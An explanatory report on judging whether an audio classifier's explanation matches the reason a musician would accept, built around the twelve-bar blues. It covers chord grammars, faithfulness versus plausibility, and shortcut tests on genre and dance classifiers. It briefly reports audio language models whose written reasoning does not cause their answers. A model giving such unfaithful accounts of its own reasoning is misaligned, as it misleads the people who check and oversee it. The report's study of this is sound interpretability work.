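# Checking whether a model's explanation of an audio decision gives the reason a person would accept

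## A twelve-bar blues and the reasons for calling it one

An audio classifier is a machine-learning model that labels a recording with, for example, the genre of a song, the instrument playing or the mood of a voice. People who rely on these labels often want to know the reasons for them, and researchers have built many methods that present a reason as a highlighted stretch of sound, a list of musical properties or a few sentences of text. The reason given may be one that no competent listener would accept, or it may be a good reason that had nothing to do with how the model produced the label.

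Suppose a classifier correctly labels B.B. King's recording "Why I Sing the Blues" as "twelve-bar blues". A musician would defend that label by pointing to the order and timing of the chords. The classifier may have relied on something else, such as the sound of King's guitar, which resembles the guitar on many other blues recordings. To tell these possibilities apart, we need to know exactly what the musician would point to, which takes a little music theory.

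### The chords of a twelve-bar blues

Someone who taps a foot to a song is tapping the beat, which *Simple Meter and Time Signatures* (Gotham, Hamm and Shaffer) defines as a pulse that regularly recurs. A bar, or measure, is a group of beats. Most blues has four beats to the bar, so twelve bars last forty-eight beats. The band repeats the same twelve bars of chords, and each pass is called a chorus.

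A chord is several notes sounding together. A key is a family of notes with one note at its centre, the tonic, which the textbook chapter *Roman Numerals and Diatonic Harmony* glosses as "home base". In the key of C major the notes run C, D, E, F, G, A, B. Musicians number the chords by the note on which they build them, as Hein explains in *The twelve bar blues*: the chord on the first note, C, is I, the chord on the fourth, F, is IV, and the chord on the fifth, G, is V. In the key of A the same three numerals stand for A, D and E. A singer who finds the song too high can move it to a lower key, and every chord keeps its numeral. (Blues players usually add a further note to each chord, which makes it a "seventh chord". The numerals stay the same.)

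The basic progression has three phrases of four bars each, which Hughes and Lavengood, in *Blues Harmony*, set out as follows:

| Bars | Chords | In the key of C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | I, I, I, I | C, C, C, C |
| 5 to 8 | IV, IV, I, I | F, F, C, C |
| 9 to 12 | V, IV, I, I | G, F, C, C |

The harmony stays on I for four bars, moves to IV at bar 5 and returns to I at bar 7. Bar 9 has the only V, bar 10 moves to IV, and the last two bars are I again. Hein transcribes "Why I Sing the Blues" as exactly this pattern, in C. Musicians vary it a good deal, but some of the chords tend to stay in place. *How the Flexibility of the Twelve Bar Blues Has Helped Shape the Jazz Language* points out that even Charlie Parker's heavily rewritten "Blues for Alice" starts on I, reaches IV in bar 5 and returns to I in bar 11.

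The order of the chords is the main reason for calling a piece a twelve-bar blues. In the basic progression, eight of the twelve bars are I, three are IV and one is V. Those bars can be arranged in 1,980 different sequences, and only one is the basic progression. So "it uses I, IV and V" is too weak a reason for the label, since plenty of songs of other kinds use the same three chords.

The sound of a guitar is not a reason to call a piece a twelve-bar blues. Parker recorded "Now's the Time", a twelve-bar blues, with saxophone, piano, bass and drums, and a guitarist can play any chords with the tone that B.B. King used. The form also appears outside the blues. Hein mentions the 1960s Batman theme, while wondering whether it is actually a blues too.

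### What a classifier takes in and gives out

A digital recording is a long list of numbers, called the waveform, each of which gives the height of the sound wave at one instant. Some classifiers work on that list directly, but many others work on a spectrogram, a grid with time along one side and frequency along the other. Each cell holds the strength of one frequency band at one moment. A sustained chord appears as a stack of horizontal lines, and a drum hit appears as a narrow vertical stripe.

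In *Towards Musically Meaningful Explanations Using Source Separation*, Haunschmid, Manilow and Widmer (2020) describe such an input for a classifier that tells guitar from piano. They sampled the sound 16,000 times per second and cut it into overlapping slices of 1,024 samples, with a new slice starting every 512 samples. They measured each slice in 128 frequency bands and trained the model on two-second snippets. Each snippet is roughly 63 slices of 128 bands, or about 8,000 numbers. None of these numbers represents a chord, a bar or a guitar, and the model learned what to do with them from labelled examples.

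The model scores each label on a fixed list and picks the label with the highest score. The genre classifiers that Kelly and Chockler (2026) examined in *I Guess That's Why They Call it the Blues* choose among the ten genres of GTZAN, a dataset of 1,000 thirty-second clips, and one of those genres is blues. The score shows how strongly the model favours a label, but not why.

The length of a model's input can rule out some reasons for its decision before anyone runs a test. At 120 beats per minute, a bar lasts two seconds and a twelve-bar chorus lasts twenty-four. Two seconds is enough to tell a guitar from a piano. But a model that received two-second snippets and averaged its scores over them could not have labelled a song "twelve-bar blues" because of the order of its chords, since it would get only one bar at a time and averaging would discard the order. Even a thirty-second clip holds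 a full chorus only at 96 beats per minute or faster.

### Decision, cause, explanation and reference reason

"The reason" for a label can mean several things, so this report uses separate terms. The *decision* is the label itself, here "twelve-bar blues". The *cause* is whatever in the recording the decision depended on. If the cause was the guitar tone, changing the tone would have changed the label, but reordering the chords would not. The *explanation* is the account of the decision that a person hears, sees or reads. The *reference reason* is the reason that competent people agree would justify the label. For King's recording, it is the chords of the basic progression, in their order and at their times.

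The cause is a fact about a model and a recording, whether or not anyone asks for an explanation. The reference reason is a fact about music and doesn't depend on any classifier. Kelly and Chockler search for the frequencies on which a label depends, but they don't call these an "explanation" because the word suggests something people can interpret, and a model may rely on features that mean nothing to anyone. Guitar tone does mean something to people, but it would still be a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the label in the data without justifying it. Kelly and Chockler say it is well known that audio classifiers often rely on musically irrelevant features.

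There are three comparisons to make between the explanation, the cause and the reference reason. *Faithfulness* is how well the explanation matches the cause, and *plausibility* is how well it matches the reference reason. Comparing the cause directly with the reference reason shows whether the model was right for the right reason.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue for keeping faithfulness and plausibility apart in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion paper about models that process text. They took the terms from earlier work by Herman and by Wiegreffe and Pinter. They call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausible if people find it convincing. Their definition of plausibility is broader than a match with the reference reason. A fluent paragraph about the sorrow in the singer's voice might convince many listeners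 that a song is a twelve-bar blues, but no musician would accept it as the reason. When competent people can write the reason down, as they can here, matching that reason is a firmer standard than convincing people.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that a test of faithfulness should not involve human judgement. If people could tell by looking at an explanation whether it was true of the model, they would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. For similar reasons, they exclude correct answers supplied by people, since a model's mistakes need explaining as much as its successes. If the classifier calls a rock song a twelve-bar blues because of the guitar, the explanation should cite the guitar, even though there is no good reason for that label.

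People who work on music also confuse the two standards. In *Explainability in Music Recommender Systems*, Afchar, Melchiorre and colleagues (2022) note that critics of explanation methods often waver between two complaints: that a method misdescribes the model, and that its output, though true of the model, makes no sense to people. They add that true reference explanations are rarely available outside the laboratory. People are unlikely to agree, for example, on the proper reason for recommending a particular song to a particular listener. The twelve-bar blues is unusual in having a reference reason that fits in three lines, so it is a good case for showing how the comparisons can give different results.

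### Four cases

Suppose for simplicity that the label is correct, that it depended on either the chords (their order and timing) or the guitar tone, and that the explanation names one of the two. That gives four cases. The last column shows what a checker who tests only plausibility would conclude.

| The label depended on | The explanation names | Faithful? | Plausible? | Right reason? | Checker's conclusion |
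|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| chords | chords | yes | yes | yes | good reason (correct) |
| guitar tone | guitar tone | yes | no | no | bad reason (correct) |
| guitar tone | chords | no | yes | no | good reason (wrong) |
| chords | guitar tone | no | no | yes | bad reason (wrong) |

The checker compares the explanation with the reference reason without examining the model. It therefore marks an explanation "good reason" if it names chords and "bad reason" if it names the guitar, regardless of what the label depended on.

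If the label depended on guitar tone and the explanation names guitar tone, the checker is right to fault the model but may well be wrong to fault the explanation, which correctly identifies what the model used. Haunschmid and colleagues deliberately created such a case. In the training data for their guitar-or-piano classifier, drums always accompanied the guitar and never the piano. The classifier was right on 99.87 per cent of test clips with the same pairing, but accuracy fell to 12.58 per cent when the researchers put the drums with the piano instead. Their explanation method, which works by removing instruments from the mix, identified the drums as the main source of the errors almost every time. No musician would accept "there are drums" as a reason for hearing a guitar, but this explanation was very useful because it showed why the classifier failed. A team that ranked explanation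 methods by plausibility would have marked this one down for a correct finding.

In the opposite mismatch, the label depended on the chords but the explanation names guitar tone, so the checker rejects a good model. This could happen innocently if the explanation method can only name instruments. It will name the guitar when the guitar was playing the chords, and a reader may take that to mean the guitar's tone. The mistake wastes time, but it also prompts someone to look more closely at the model, which has a fair chance of correcting it.

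If a model correctly labels a recording a twelve-bar blues because of its guitar tone, but its explanation names the chords, a checker has no reason to look closer, because a musician would have given the same explanation. The model may then fail on recordings where the tone and chords don't occur together. It may miss "Now's the Time", which has no guitar, and pick out rock songs that have the right guitar tone but the wrong chords. Jacovi and Goldberg make the same point with a higher-stakes example, in which a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that situation.

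Such explanations are easy to produce. Jacovi and Goldberg describe training a separate text generator on explanations that people have written, then having it comment on the model's decisions. People who explain why a song is a twelve-bar blues talk about chords, so the generator will too. A model can also produce such explanations without a separate generator. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that in some audio language models, which take in sound and answer in text, the written reasoning has no causal effect on the answer.

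The checker then learns little about the model. Suppose a classifier correctly labels a hundred recordings, thirty because of the chords and seventy because of guitar tone, and the generator names the chords every time. All hundred explanations pass, although seventy give the wrong cause. Now suppose the generator names the chords only nine times in ten, at the same rate whichever feature caused the label. Ninety explanations pass, and twenty-seven of those are for labels that depended on the chords. That is thirty per cent, the same share as before the check. A pass gives information about the model only if the generator names the chords more often when they were the cause, and establishing that requires testing faithfulness.

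Using both tests tells us much more than using one. If an explanation matches both the cause and the reference reason, then the cause matches the reference reason, and the model was right for the right reason. If the explanation passes one test and fails the other, the label had some other cause. If it fails both, we can't tell whether the cause matches the reference reason. In the table, failing both would mean that the label depended on the chords, because the table allows only two candidates, but in a real recording the label may have depended on the drums or on hiss from an old tape.

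This reasoning treats a match as all or nothing. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that a strictly faithful explanation will ever be found, and would rather measure faithfulness by degrees. That weakens the inference. If a label depended mostly on guitar tone and a little on the chords, an explanation that named only the chords would be fully plausible but only slightly faithful. Anyone who counted that as a pass would conclude that the model had recognised a twelve-bar blues by its chords, when it had relied mostly on guitar tone.

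## Writing down the reason a person would accept

A checker needs the reference reason in writing, exact enough that two checkers comparing an explanation with it would reach the same verdict. The basic twelve-bar progression looks like a good place to start because it has a set chord for each bar. A checker could compare those chords with the ones in a recording and count the bars that match.

### Matching bar by bar

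This method fails on "Steve's Blues". Jazzomat's *Steve Turre "Steve's Blues"*, an entry in the Weimar Jazz Database of transcribed solos, lists the chords under a trombone solo Turre recorded in 1987. The key is F, so I is F, IV is B♭ and V is C. The database puts the piece in the tonality class "blues".

| Bar | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
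| Basic progression | F | F | F | F | B♭ | B♭ | F | F | C | B♭ | F | F |
| "Steve's Blues" | F7 | B♭7 | F7 | F7 | B♭7 | B♭7 | F7 | Am7, D7 | Gm7 | C7 | F7 | C7 |

The "m" marks a minor chord, whose middle note is lower than in a major chord, and the "7" marks an added seventh. Even if the checker ignores the sevenths, only seven bars match (1, 3 to 7 and 11).

If the checker decided that seven matching bars were enough, a song that stayed on I throughout would also pass, because eight bars of the basic progression are I. Other examples make the problem worse. *Surprising Harmonies* (Pachet, 1999) gives the chords of Charlie Parker's "Now's the Time", and Jazzomat's *Charlie Parker "Blues for Alice"* gives the chords of that tune, which is more elaborate. *A Generative Grammar for Jazz Chord Sequences* (Steedman, 1984) discusses two sequences that fall outside the form: "Hey Joe", as Jimi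 Hendrix played it, and an otherwise ordinary blues that starts on IV.

| Chords | Bars that match | Twelve-bar blues? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary blues, but with IV in bar 1 and V in bar 10 | 10 | no |
| "Now's the Time" | 8 | yes |
| I in every bar | 8 | no |
| "Steve's Blues" | 7 | yes |
| "Hey Joe" | 6 | no |
| "Blues for Alice" | 2 | yes |

No cut-off on the count separates the blues from the rest. The count weights every bar and every departure equally, while musicians regard some chord changes as trivial and others as enough to stop a piece being a blues.

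### Steedman's grammar

Musicians who alter the chords of a blues mostly replace them with others that serve the same function, and Steedman compares the result to a paraphrase. In *Formal Grammars for Computational Musical Analysis* (2003), he noted that jazz musicians recognise in principle infinitely many variations as twelve-bar blues, so no list could include them all. His solution was a generative grammar, a device from logic and linguistics that builds sequences from rules. The grammar starts with a skeleton sequence and applies rules that each replace some chords with others that take up the same time. A sequence counts as a twelve-bar blues if some series of these rules produces it.

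Most of the work depends on sevenths. A dominant seventh chord makes listeners expect the chord whose lowest note, or root, is a fifth below its own, so C7 leads to F, and F7 leads to B♭. In numerals, V7 leads to I and I7 leads to IV. (Blues players also add sevenths that lead nowhere in particular. Steedman treats these separately, although the two kinds use the same keys on a piano, and an optional rule lets plain chords take them.)

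These are his rules in words, with examples in F:

| Rule | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sets up six blocks of two bars each: I, I7, IV, I, V7, I | F, F7, B♭, F, C7, F |
| 1 | Splits a chord into two copies, each half as long | F becomes F, F |
| 2 | Splits a chord into itself and the chord a fourth above | F becomes F, B♭ |
| 3 | Puts before a leading seventh chord another seventh chord that leads to it | C, C7 becomes Gm7, C7 |
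| 4 | Replaces a leading chord with one a semitone above its destination | D7, Gm7 becomes A♭m7, Gm7 |
| 5 | Turns three copies of a chord into a climb | F, F, F becomes F, Gm, Am |
| 6 | Turns the second of two copies into a diminished seventh, a tense passing chord, before certain chords | F, F, Gm7 becomes F, F♯°7, Gm7 |

Rule 3 can apply to its own results. Once Gm7 comes before C7, the rule can put D7 before Gm7, then Am7 before D7, and so on backwards through the song. The chord it replaces must not already be a leading seventh or the product of an earlier substitution, or the process could go on forever. The new chord can be minor only if the next one is major.

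These rules produce the first eleven bars of "Steve's Blues". Rule 0 supplies the blocks. Rule 2 splits the first into F and B♭, which gives bars 1 and 2, and Rule 1 splits the next two blocks to give bars 3 to 6. Rule 1 then splits the remaining blocks, and splits bar 8 again into halves. That leaves the four bars where the piece departs furthest from the basic progression:

| Step | Bar 7 | Bar 8 | Bar 9 | Bar 10 |
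|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the splits | F | F, F | C | C7 |
| Rule 3, before C7 | F | F, F | Gm7 | C7 |
| Rule 3, before Gm7 | F | F, D7 | Gm7 | C7 |
| Rule 3, before D7 | F | Am7, D7 | Gm7 | C7 |

The database lists the last line, which also shows the reason for each unfamiliar chord. Am7 leads to D7, D7 to Gm7, Gm7 to C7, and C7 to the F in bar 11. The basic progression already arrives there, so the run is just a longer approach.

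The same rule explains the opening of "Blues for Alice". Its first four bars are F, then Em7♭5 and A7, then Dm7 and G7, then Cm7 and F7. Each chord after the first leads to the next, and the chain reaches B♭, the IV chord, in bar 5. The template matched one of those four bars, but under the grammar they form an elaborated progression from I to IV.

### What the grammar rejects

The rules also explain why a small change can stop a sequence from being a twelve-bar blues. An extra IV in bar 2 is harmless, and W.C. Handy's "St. Louis Blues" has one. Moving that IV to bar 1 produces the sequence that scored ten in the table, and Steedman says that sequence is not a twelve-bar blues. Rule 2 can't produce it, because it always keeps the original chord in the first half of the block and puts the new one in the second. According to Steedman, the first half carries more metrical stress, so a change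 there alters the character of the harmony.

He also rejects an ordinary blues with V7 in bar 7, though he calls it "perfectly musical", because Rule 3 allows a leading chord only before another leading seventh, and bar 8 has a plain I chord.

"Hey Joe" has twelve bars and ends each four-bar phrase on I, and Steedman calls it a close relative of the twelve-bar blues. Its chords approach I through IV, by a chain of fourths, whereas a blues approaches I through V. Steedman could write a rule for that chain, but he doubted that anyone would call the song a twelve-bar blues, since it lacks the final move from V to I.

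As published, though, the grammar can't produce the C7 in bar 12 of "Steve's Blues", because Rule 3 requires a leading seventh to follow and the sequence ends there. Players use that C7 to lead into the F that begins the next chorus. "Now's the Time" ends in the same way. The grammar also can't produce the basic progression, because it gives the last phrase as V, V, I, I instead of V, IV, I, I. Steedman knew this and explains in a footnote that he left out the rule for the second ending because it would apply almost nowhere else. A checker who treated his rules as complete would therefore fail to recognize "Why I Sing the Blues" as a twelve-bar blues.

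Two additions would fix both problems. One would let the third phrase run V, IV, I, I, and the other would let the last bar lead back to I when another chorus follows. The need for these additions shows how little the rules were tested. Steedman worked from nine sequences in Jerry Coker's 1964 manual *Improvising Jazz*, and his rules reproduced them except for the kind of seventh in three bars of one example. For the sequences the rules should exclude, he relied on his own ear and invited other musicians to judge. He also accepted some odd results of applying Rule 3 repeatedly, including one he thought "may not be very good". He aimed to describe possible twelve-bar blues, good or bad, and a reference for the label needs to do the same.

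### "Solar"

François Pachet, a computer scientist at Sony's laboratory in Paris, wrote similar substitution rules for jazz in general. *Surprising Harmonies* includes several that overlap with Steedman's, such as preparing a chord with its seventh, and others that don't, such as replacing a major chord with its relative minor (C with A minor). Pachet notes that no series of his rules produces C, E♭7, A♭7 and D♭maj7, the chords with which the pianist Bill Evans ended a tune. He says that finding a small set of rules that covers all jazz chord sequences, and nothing else, is still a research problem.

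Whether "Solar" is a blues is a harder question. Pachet addressed it in a chapter that he lists in *Publications* as *Computer Analysis of Jazz Chord Sequences. Is Solar a Blues?* (2000).

"Solar", which Miles Davis recorded, has much in common with "Blues for Alice". Both last twelve bars and begin on I, which is C minor in "Solar". In bars 3 and 4, "Solar" moves through Gm7 and C7 to reach F, the IV chord, in bar 5. "Blues for Alice" makes the same move in bar 4, in another key. After that the tunes differ. The F chord in "Solar" turns minor in bar 7 and leads to E♭ in bar 9, and by bar 11, where a blues would be back on I, the harmony has reached D♭.

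Someone who hears "Solar" as a blues may be responding to its length and to the IV in bar 5, and may hear the later chords as a long detour. Steedman's rules always leave I at the start of bar 11, so they would reject the tune. In *Jazz Harmonic Analysis as Optimal Tonality Segmentation*, Choi (2011) criticizes both Steedman's approach and Pachet's on the grounds that no grammar is likely to cover all possible chord changes, and a rule-based program can't find a suitable analysis without the rules for it. *Blues for Alice* (2026), a mathematical study of Parker's tune, criticizes syntactic approaches more sharply, claiming that they miss what musicians experience as they move between key areas.

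But rejecting "Solar" may be right. *Expanding on the blues approaches to solar*, a lesson for jazz students from Maricopa Community Colleges, uses the tune to go beyond the twelve-bar formula and says it is not a minor blues "by the strictest definitions". There are similar cases. *Wayne Shorter and the 12-Bar Blues Form* (Schenkius, 2017) examines how the form relates to pieces by the saxophonist Wayne Shorter, where its usual features may not be easy to hear on the surface.

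When a rule set rejects a song that listeners call a blues, the rules may lack something that competent listeners hear, or the listeners may be using the word "blues" more loosely than the rules do. A checker can find out which by asking musicians to point to the bars that make the song a blues for them. If they point to a chord move that the rules leave out, the rules need to change. If they disagree about the label, the song has no settled reference reason, and it is better to leave it out of a test than to count it for or against a model.

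### The form and the genre

Some of that looseness comes from the word "blues", which names both a musical form and a genre. The two overlap, but neither includes the other. "Key to the Highway" is a blues standard with an eight-bar chorus. Muddy Waters's "Hoochie Coochie Man" has sixteen bars, because it stays on the I chord for eight bars instead of four before it continues like a twelve-bar blues. Both songs belong to the genre without having the twelve-bar form. Chuck Berry's "Johnny B. Goode" has the form but is usually classified as rock and roll.

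The Weimar Jazz Database records style and tonality class separately. It lists the style of "Steve's Blues" as "postbop", a kind of modern jazz, and the style of "Blues for Alice" as "bebop", but the tonality class of both as "blues".

The labels "twelve-bar blues" and "blues" call for different reasons. The chords justify "twelve-bar blues", but "blues" in GTZAN is a genre label, and the dataset has separate classes for jazz and rock. A listener defending the genre label might mention the chords, but might also mention the singing, the shuffle rhythm or the way the guitarist bends the notes. Someone who tested a GTZAN classifier against the basic twelve-bar progression would wrongly accept the chords as a reason to label "Johnny B. Goode" as blues, and would wrongly count their absence against a correct blues label for "Key to the Highway".

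The reference for the genre is therefore harder to write, and people are likely to disagree about it more. For the form, almost everyone who knows the term would point to the chords, though they may still disagree about what the chords are.

### When people hear different chords

Pachet and the Weimar database give slightly different chords for "Blues for Alice". In bar 7, Pachet has A minor throughout, while the database has A minor and then D7. In bar 11, Pachet has F7, while the database has F major seventh and then D minor. The roots agree for a total of eleven of the twelve bars, or about 92 per cent of the time.

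Even this small difference can change a verdict. With the two additions suggested above, and with Pachet's plain minor chords read as minor sevenths, Steedman's grammar accepts Pachet's version of the tune. It rejects the database's version because of the D minor in bar 11. Rule 3 allows D7 there, since the next chord is minor, but not D minor. Pachet's relative-minor rule would let D minor stand in for F. No musician would use that chord to decide whether Parker's tune is a twelve-bar blues.

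Researchers who build chord-recognition software have measured such disagreements on a larger scale. *DECIBEL* (2020), a paper on recognising chords in popular music, cites a collection of 50 songs for which four professional musicians each wrote down the chords. Their labels overlapped for an average of 73 per cent of the music, even though the comparison used only major and minor chords. The paper also cites differences of over 15 per cent between trained annotators on a single song. Annotators agree more often on the root alone, for which *From Discord to Harmony* (2025) gives published figures of between 76 and 92 per cent.

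If the 73 per cent figure held for the blues, two musicians would disagree on about three bars in every twelve. But that collection consists of popular songs, many with denser arrangements than a small blues band would play, so the figure may be too low for blues. "Blues for Alice" is at the top of the range for roots, though its chords are far more complicated than those of most blues.

Not every cause of these disagreements should affect the reference. *Serenade* (2023) lists three causes: personal habits, such as a preference for writing chords in their simplest position; outside constraints, such as writing for different instruments; and ambiguity in the music itself. A checker can remove many differences of habit by setting a notation beforehand, for instance by treating F, F7 and F major seventh as the same chord. If the bass suggests one chord and the piano another, the recording supports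 two answers, and the reference should allow both.

*Chord Label Personalization through Deep Learning of Integrated Harmonic Interval-based Representations* (2017) goes further, raising the possibility that no single annotation is best and that how well a label fits may depend on its audience. Its program learns to produce different chord labels for different annotators. The same idea applies to reference reasons, up to a point. A beginner with a guitar might hear F in bar 8 of "Steve's Blues", while a jazz pianist would hear Am7 and D7, and either could correctly explain why the piece is a twelve-bar blues.

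### Allowing more than one reason

A usable reference can combine fixed points with room for variation. One for the twelve-bar blues might read:

- The chords repeat every twelve bars, or would do so if the band played another chorus.
- Bar 1 is I and bar 5 is IV.
- V occurs in bar 9 or bar 10, and I returns in bar 11.
- Any other bar may hold these chords or chords that lead to them.

This version gives the right answer for all six rows of the second table and for "Why I Sing the Blues". It rejects "Solar", which has D♭ in bar 11. Both published versions of "Blues for Alice" pass because they agree on every fixed point, so the annotators' disagreement no longer affects the result.

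The short version also makes mistakes. Steedman rejected the blues with V7 in bar 7, but the short version accepts it because the V7 leads to the I in bar 8. It also rejects the most elaborate of Coker's nine examples, which doesn't begin on I because its chain of leading chords starts in bar 1. A checker could add a condition for each case, but every addition makes the reference harder to apply consistently. The short version is probably good enough if the test recordings are ordinary blues, but if they include a lot of bebop, the checker would do better to start from Steedman's rules.

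An explanation needs to match enough of the reference to justify the label. "IV arrives in bar 5" is true of "Steve's Blues" but also of "Solar", so it is too weak on its own. "IV arrives in bar 5, and V leads back to I in bar 11" rules out both "Solar" and "Hey Joe". A musician might instead recite all twelve chords, which would also be acceptable. Before adding a reason to the list, a checker should look for a song that fits it but does not have the form. A longer list also makes it easier for an explanation to match a reason by luck.

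If annotators still disagree about a fixed point, the checker can keep all their versions. The simplest policy is to accept an explanation that matches any one of them, but a single careless annotator can then let a bad explanation through. The checker can also give credit in proportion to the number of annotators who agree, so that a chord three out of four people hear is worth 0.75. *From Discord to Harmony* offers another refinement, scoring chords by how close their notes are. An annotator who hears Am where another hears F loses less than one who hears F♯, since Am and F have two notes in common.

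Whatever the policy, human disagreement limits how much a score can show. *DECIBEL* reports that good chord-recognition programs score about 80 per cent against a single reference annotation. That is higher than the average overlap between the four professionals, although the two figures come from different sets of songs. An explanation that named the chords exactly as one competent musician heard them could still score only 75 per cent against another musician's version. The checker should therefore score the annotators against each other first, and treat their agreement as the standard for a good explanation.

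The reference also needs times, because an explanation may point to a moment in the recording without naming a chord. "Steve's Blues" runs at about 204 beats per minute, so a bar lasts 1.17 seconds. The IV of bar 5 begins about 4.7 seconds into each chorus and the I of bar 11 about 11.7 seconds in, so an explanation that highlights only the first three seconds misses both chords.

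## Finding out what the model's decision depended on

### What the input allows

The whole form can cause a label only if it fits inside the model's window. At a tempo of T beats per minute, a 48-beat chorus lasts 2,880/T seconds, so it fits in a window of W seconds only if T is at least 2,880/W.

| Window | Slowest tempo for a full chorus | Bars at 120 beats per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 96 | 15 |
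| 10 seconds | 288 | 5 |
| 2 seconds | 1,440 | 1 |

A thirty-second clip is too short to hold a full chorus of a slow blues, and a ten-second window is too short for a full chorus of almost any blues. Even at about 204 beats per minute, ten seconds of "Steve's Blues" covers only eight and a half bars.

Where the window starts also matters. A thirty-second clip cut at random from a twelve-bar blues at 96 beats per minute will usually hold the end of one chorus and the beginning of the next. It contains all twelve bars, but the model would have to identify which one starts the chorus. A clip is sure to contain a chorus from bar 1 to bar 12 only if it lasts nearly two choruses, or 96 beats, and fitting that into thirty seconds requires a tempo of about 192 beats per minute.

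In *The "Horse" Inside*, Sturm (2016) worked out limits of this kind for a classifier of ballroom dance music before he ran any experiments on it. The classifier labelled ten-second segments separately and went with the majority. Within each segment, it compared the sound with itself at delays of up to four seconds. A one-bar pattern has to occur twice in four seconds to register, which in four-beat time requires a tempo above 120 beats per minute. A twelve-bar pattern would require 1,440. The classifier also discarded any detail in the spectrum finer than about eleven semitones, nearly an octave, so Sturm concluded that it could not be using melody or harmony. If one of its labels had been "twelve-bar blues", a checker could have ruled out the chords as the reason for that label without testing the classifier on any music.

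A model whose window is long enough to hold the whole twelve-bar form could have used the form, but it may not have. Even a model with a shorter window could have used part of it. At 120 beats per minute, the V, IV, I of bars 9 to 11 takes six seconds, so a model with a ten-second window could label a blues by its last phrase. To find out whether a model used all or part of the form, a checker has to change the recording and see what happens to the label.

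### Changes that should not matter

In Germany at the start of the twentieth century, a horse named Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was responding to involuntary cues from whoever asked the question. Sturm and Flexer point out in *A Review of Validity and its Relationship to Music Information Research* that Pfungst kept the questions the same and changed how people posed them. Giving Hans more sums would not have exposed his reliance on the cues.

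In *On horses in MIR*, a paper on music information retrieval, Sturm (2014) calls a system a "horse" if it appears capable of a remarkable human feat but actually relies on irrelevant characteristics. A music classifier that is a horse gets its labels right through shortcuts. High accuracy can't rule this out, because a shortcut that predicts the label in the training data usually predicts it in the test data too. Sturm tested for horses by changing something that should make no difference to the label. A system is a horse if an experimenter can get any label they like this way.

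He applied the idea to genre classifiers in *A simple method* (2014). According to Sturm and Flexer, filtering that listeners could not hear lowered accuracy to chance or raised it to 100 per cent. They also cite a 2016 study of a genre classifier that relied on infrasound, which is too low for people to hear.

The ballroom study shows most clearly how such tests can narrow down a cause. Its classifier used the method that had won a 2013 competition on Latin music with an accuracy of 77.6 per cent. Sturm trained it on 492 half-minute recordings from the BALLROOM dataset, which has seven dance labels, and it then labelled 190 of 206 test recordings correctly. He changed the speed of each of those 190 in steps of 1 per cent, without changing the pitch, until the label was wrong. He did the same to the other 16 until the label was right. Speed changes of at most about 6 per cent could lower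 accuracy to about 14 per cent, which is chance, or raise it to 100 per cent. Changing the pitch by as much as 16 per cent, without changing the speed, made little difference.

That pointed to timing, which could mean a dance's characteristic rhythm or just its tempo. Sturm therefore made 200 recordings of evenly spaced bursts of noise, with no rhythm beyond the spacing, and the classifier confidently assigned them to different dances according to how fast the bursts came. Stressing every third burst did not make it more likely to choose "waltz". When he changed only the tempo of the cha chas in the test set, the classifier labelled them all rumbas at about 96 beats per minute, tangos at 130, waltzes at 142 and sambas at 146. Finally, he generated 6,020 random rhythms using the instruments and tempo of a jive. The classifier labelled 447 of them with maximum confidence, including 128 as jives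 and 122 as waltzes.

The shortcut came from the data in BALLROOM, whose recordings were from a website for ballroom dancers. Competition rules confine each dance to a narrow range of tempos (120 to 128 beats per minute for a cha cha). Sturm got about the same accuracy from a program that used only the tempo, after he doubled or halved it for certain dances.

These results exaggerate how easily the classifier failed, because Sturm searched for a damaging change to each recording separately. When he applied the same set of speed changes, of up to 15 per cent, to every recording, about 47 per cent of the altered cha chas and 66 per cent of the altered waltzes kept their labels. But the finding about tempo has held up. Sturm and Flexer trained seven simpler models on BALLROOM, with accuracies between 66 and 72 per cent, and speed changes of up to 15 per cent reduced all seven to chance. Those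 models still scored 62 to 68 per cent on a larger set of recordings that other researchers had downloaded from the same website over a decade later, so new test data from the same source would not have revealed the problem.

Whether tempo is a good reason to call a recording a cha cha depends on what the label means. If it means music fit for a cha cha competition, tempo is a good reason, because a recording at 140 beats per minute breaks the rules. If it refers to a rhythm, a small change of tempo should make no difference. A checker therefore needs to know the reference reason before deciding which changes are irrelevant. For the twelve-bar blues, the reference reason doesn't include a key, an instrument or a particular tempo, so a checker can vary all three.

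### What GTZAN's blues clips contain

For genre labels, the dataset is the first place to look for shortcuts. Sturm (2014), in *The State of the Art Ten Years After*, identified the music in the GTZAN dataset, which had circulated for a decade without a list of its contents. The hundred blues clips come from only nine artists. Seventeen are by Robert Johnson, and Clifton Chenier and Buckwheat Zydeco, who play zydeco, an accordion-led dance music from Louisiana, have twelve each. Across all ten genres, Sturm found 50 exact repetitions, 21 more clips that he suspected came from the same recording as another clip, and 52 that arguably belonged under a different label.

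With so few artists, a model can do well by learning what each one sounds like. Sturm tested this by putting all of each artist's clips in either the training set or the test set, and by removing the repeats. One of his systems, SRCAM, labelled a clip by finding a few training clips that together resembled it. Its accuracy fell by 22 percentage points, and its F-score for blues fell by 62 points. That F-score combines the share of blues clips the system found with the share of its "blues" labels that were right.

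The drop is strong evidence that SRCAM had relied on artists or their recordings, but it probably overstates how much. Separating the artists also meant training on only four or five of the nine, and a system trained on four blues artists may fail on Robert Johnson simply because its training data included too little blues.

GTZAN also can't be used to test whether a model recognises the twelve-bar form, because its "blues" is a genre label. Experiments on GTZAN classifiers are therefore relevant to the running example only as a warning about how such models behave.

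### The frequencies behind a label

Sturm's tests check a guess about the cause of a decision, such as tempo. FreqReX, which Kelly and Chockler published in January 2026, searches for the cause without a starting guess. It only needs to submit sounds to the model and read the resulting labels and scores, so it works without access to the model's internals.

It first applies a Fourier transform, which rewrites a recording as a sum of steady tones, each with its own frequency, strength and starting point. A GTZAN clip becomes about 240,000 of these. The tool can then delete any of the tones, turn the rest back into sound and ask the model for a label. Kelly and Chockler define three kinds of subset:

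- A *sufficient* subset gets the original label by itself, and no smaller part of it does.
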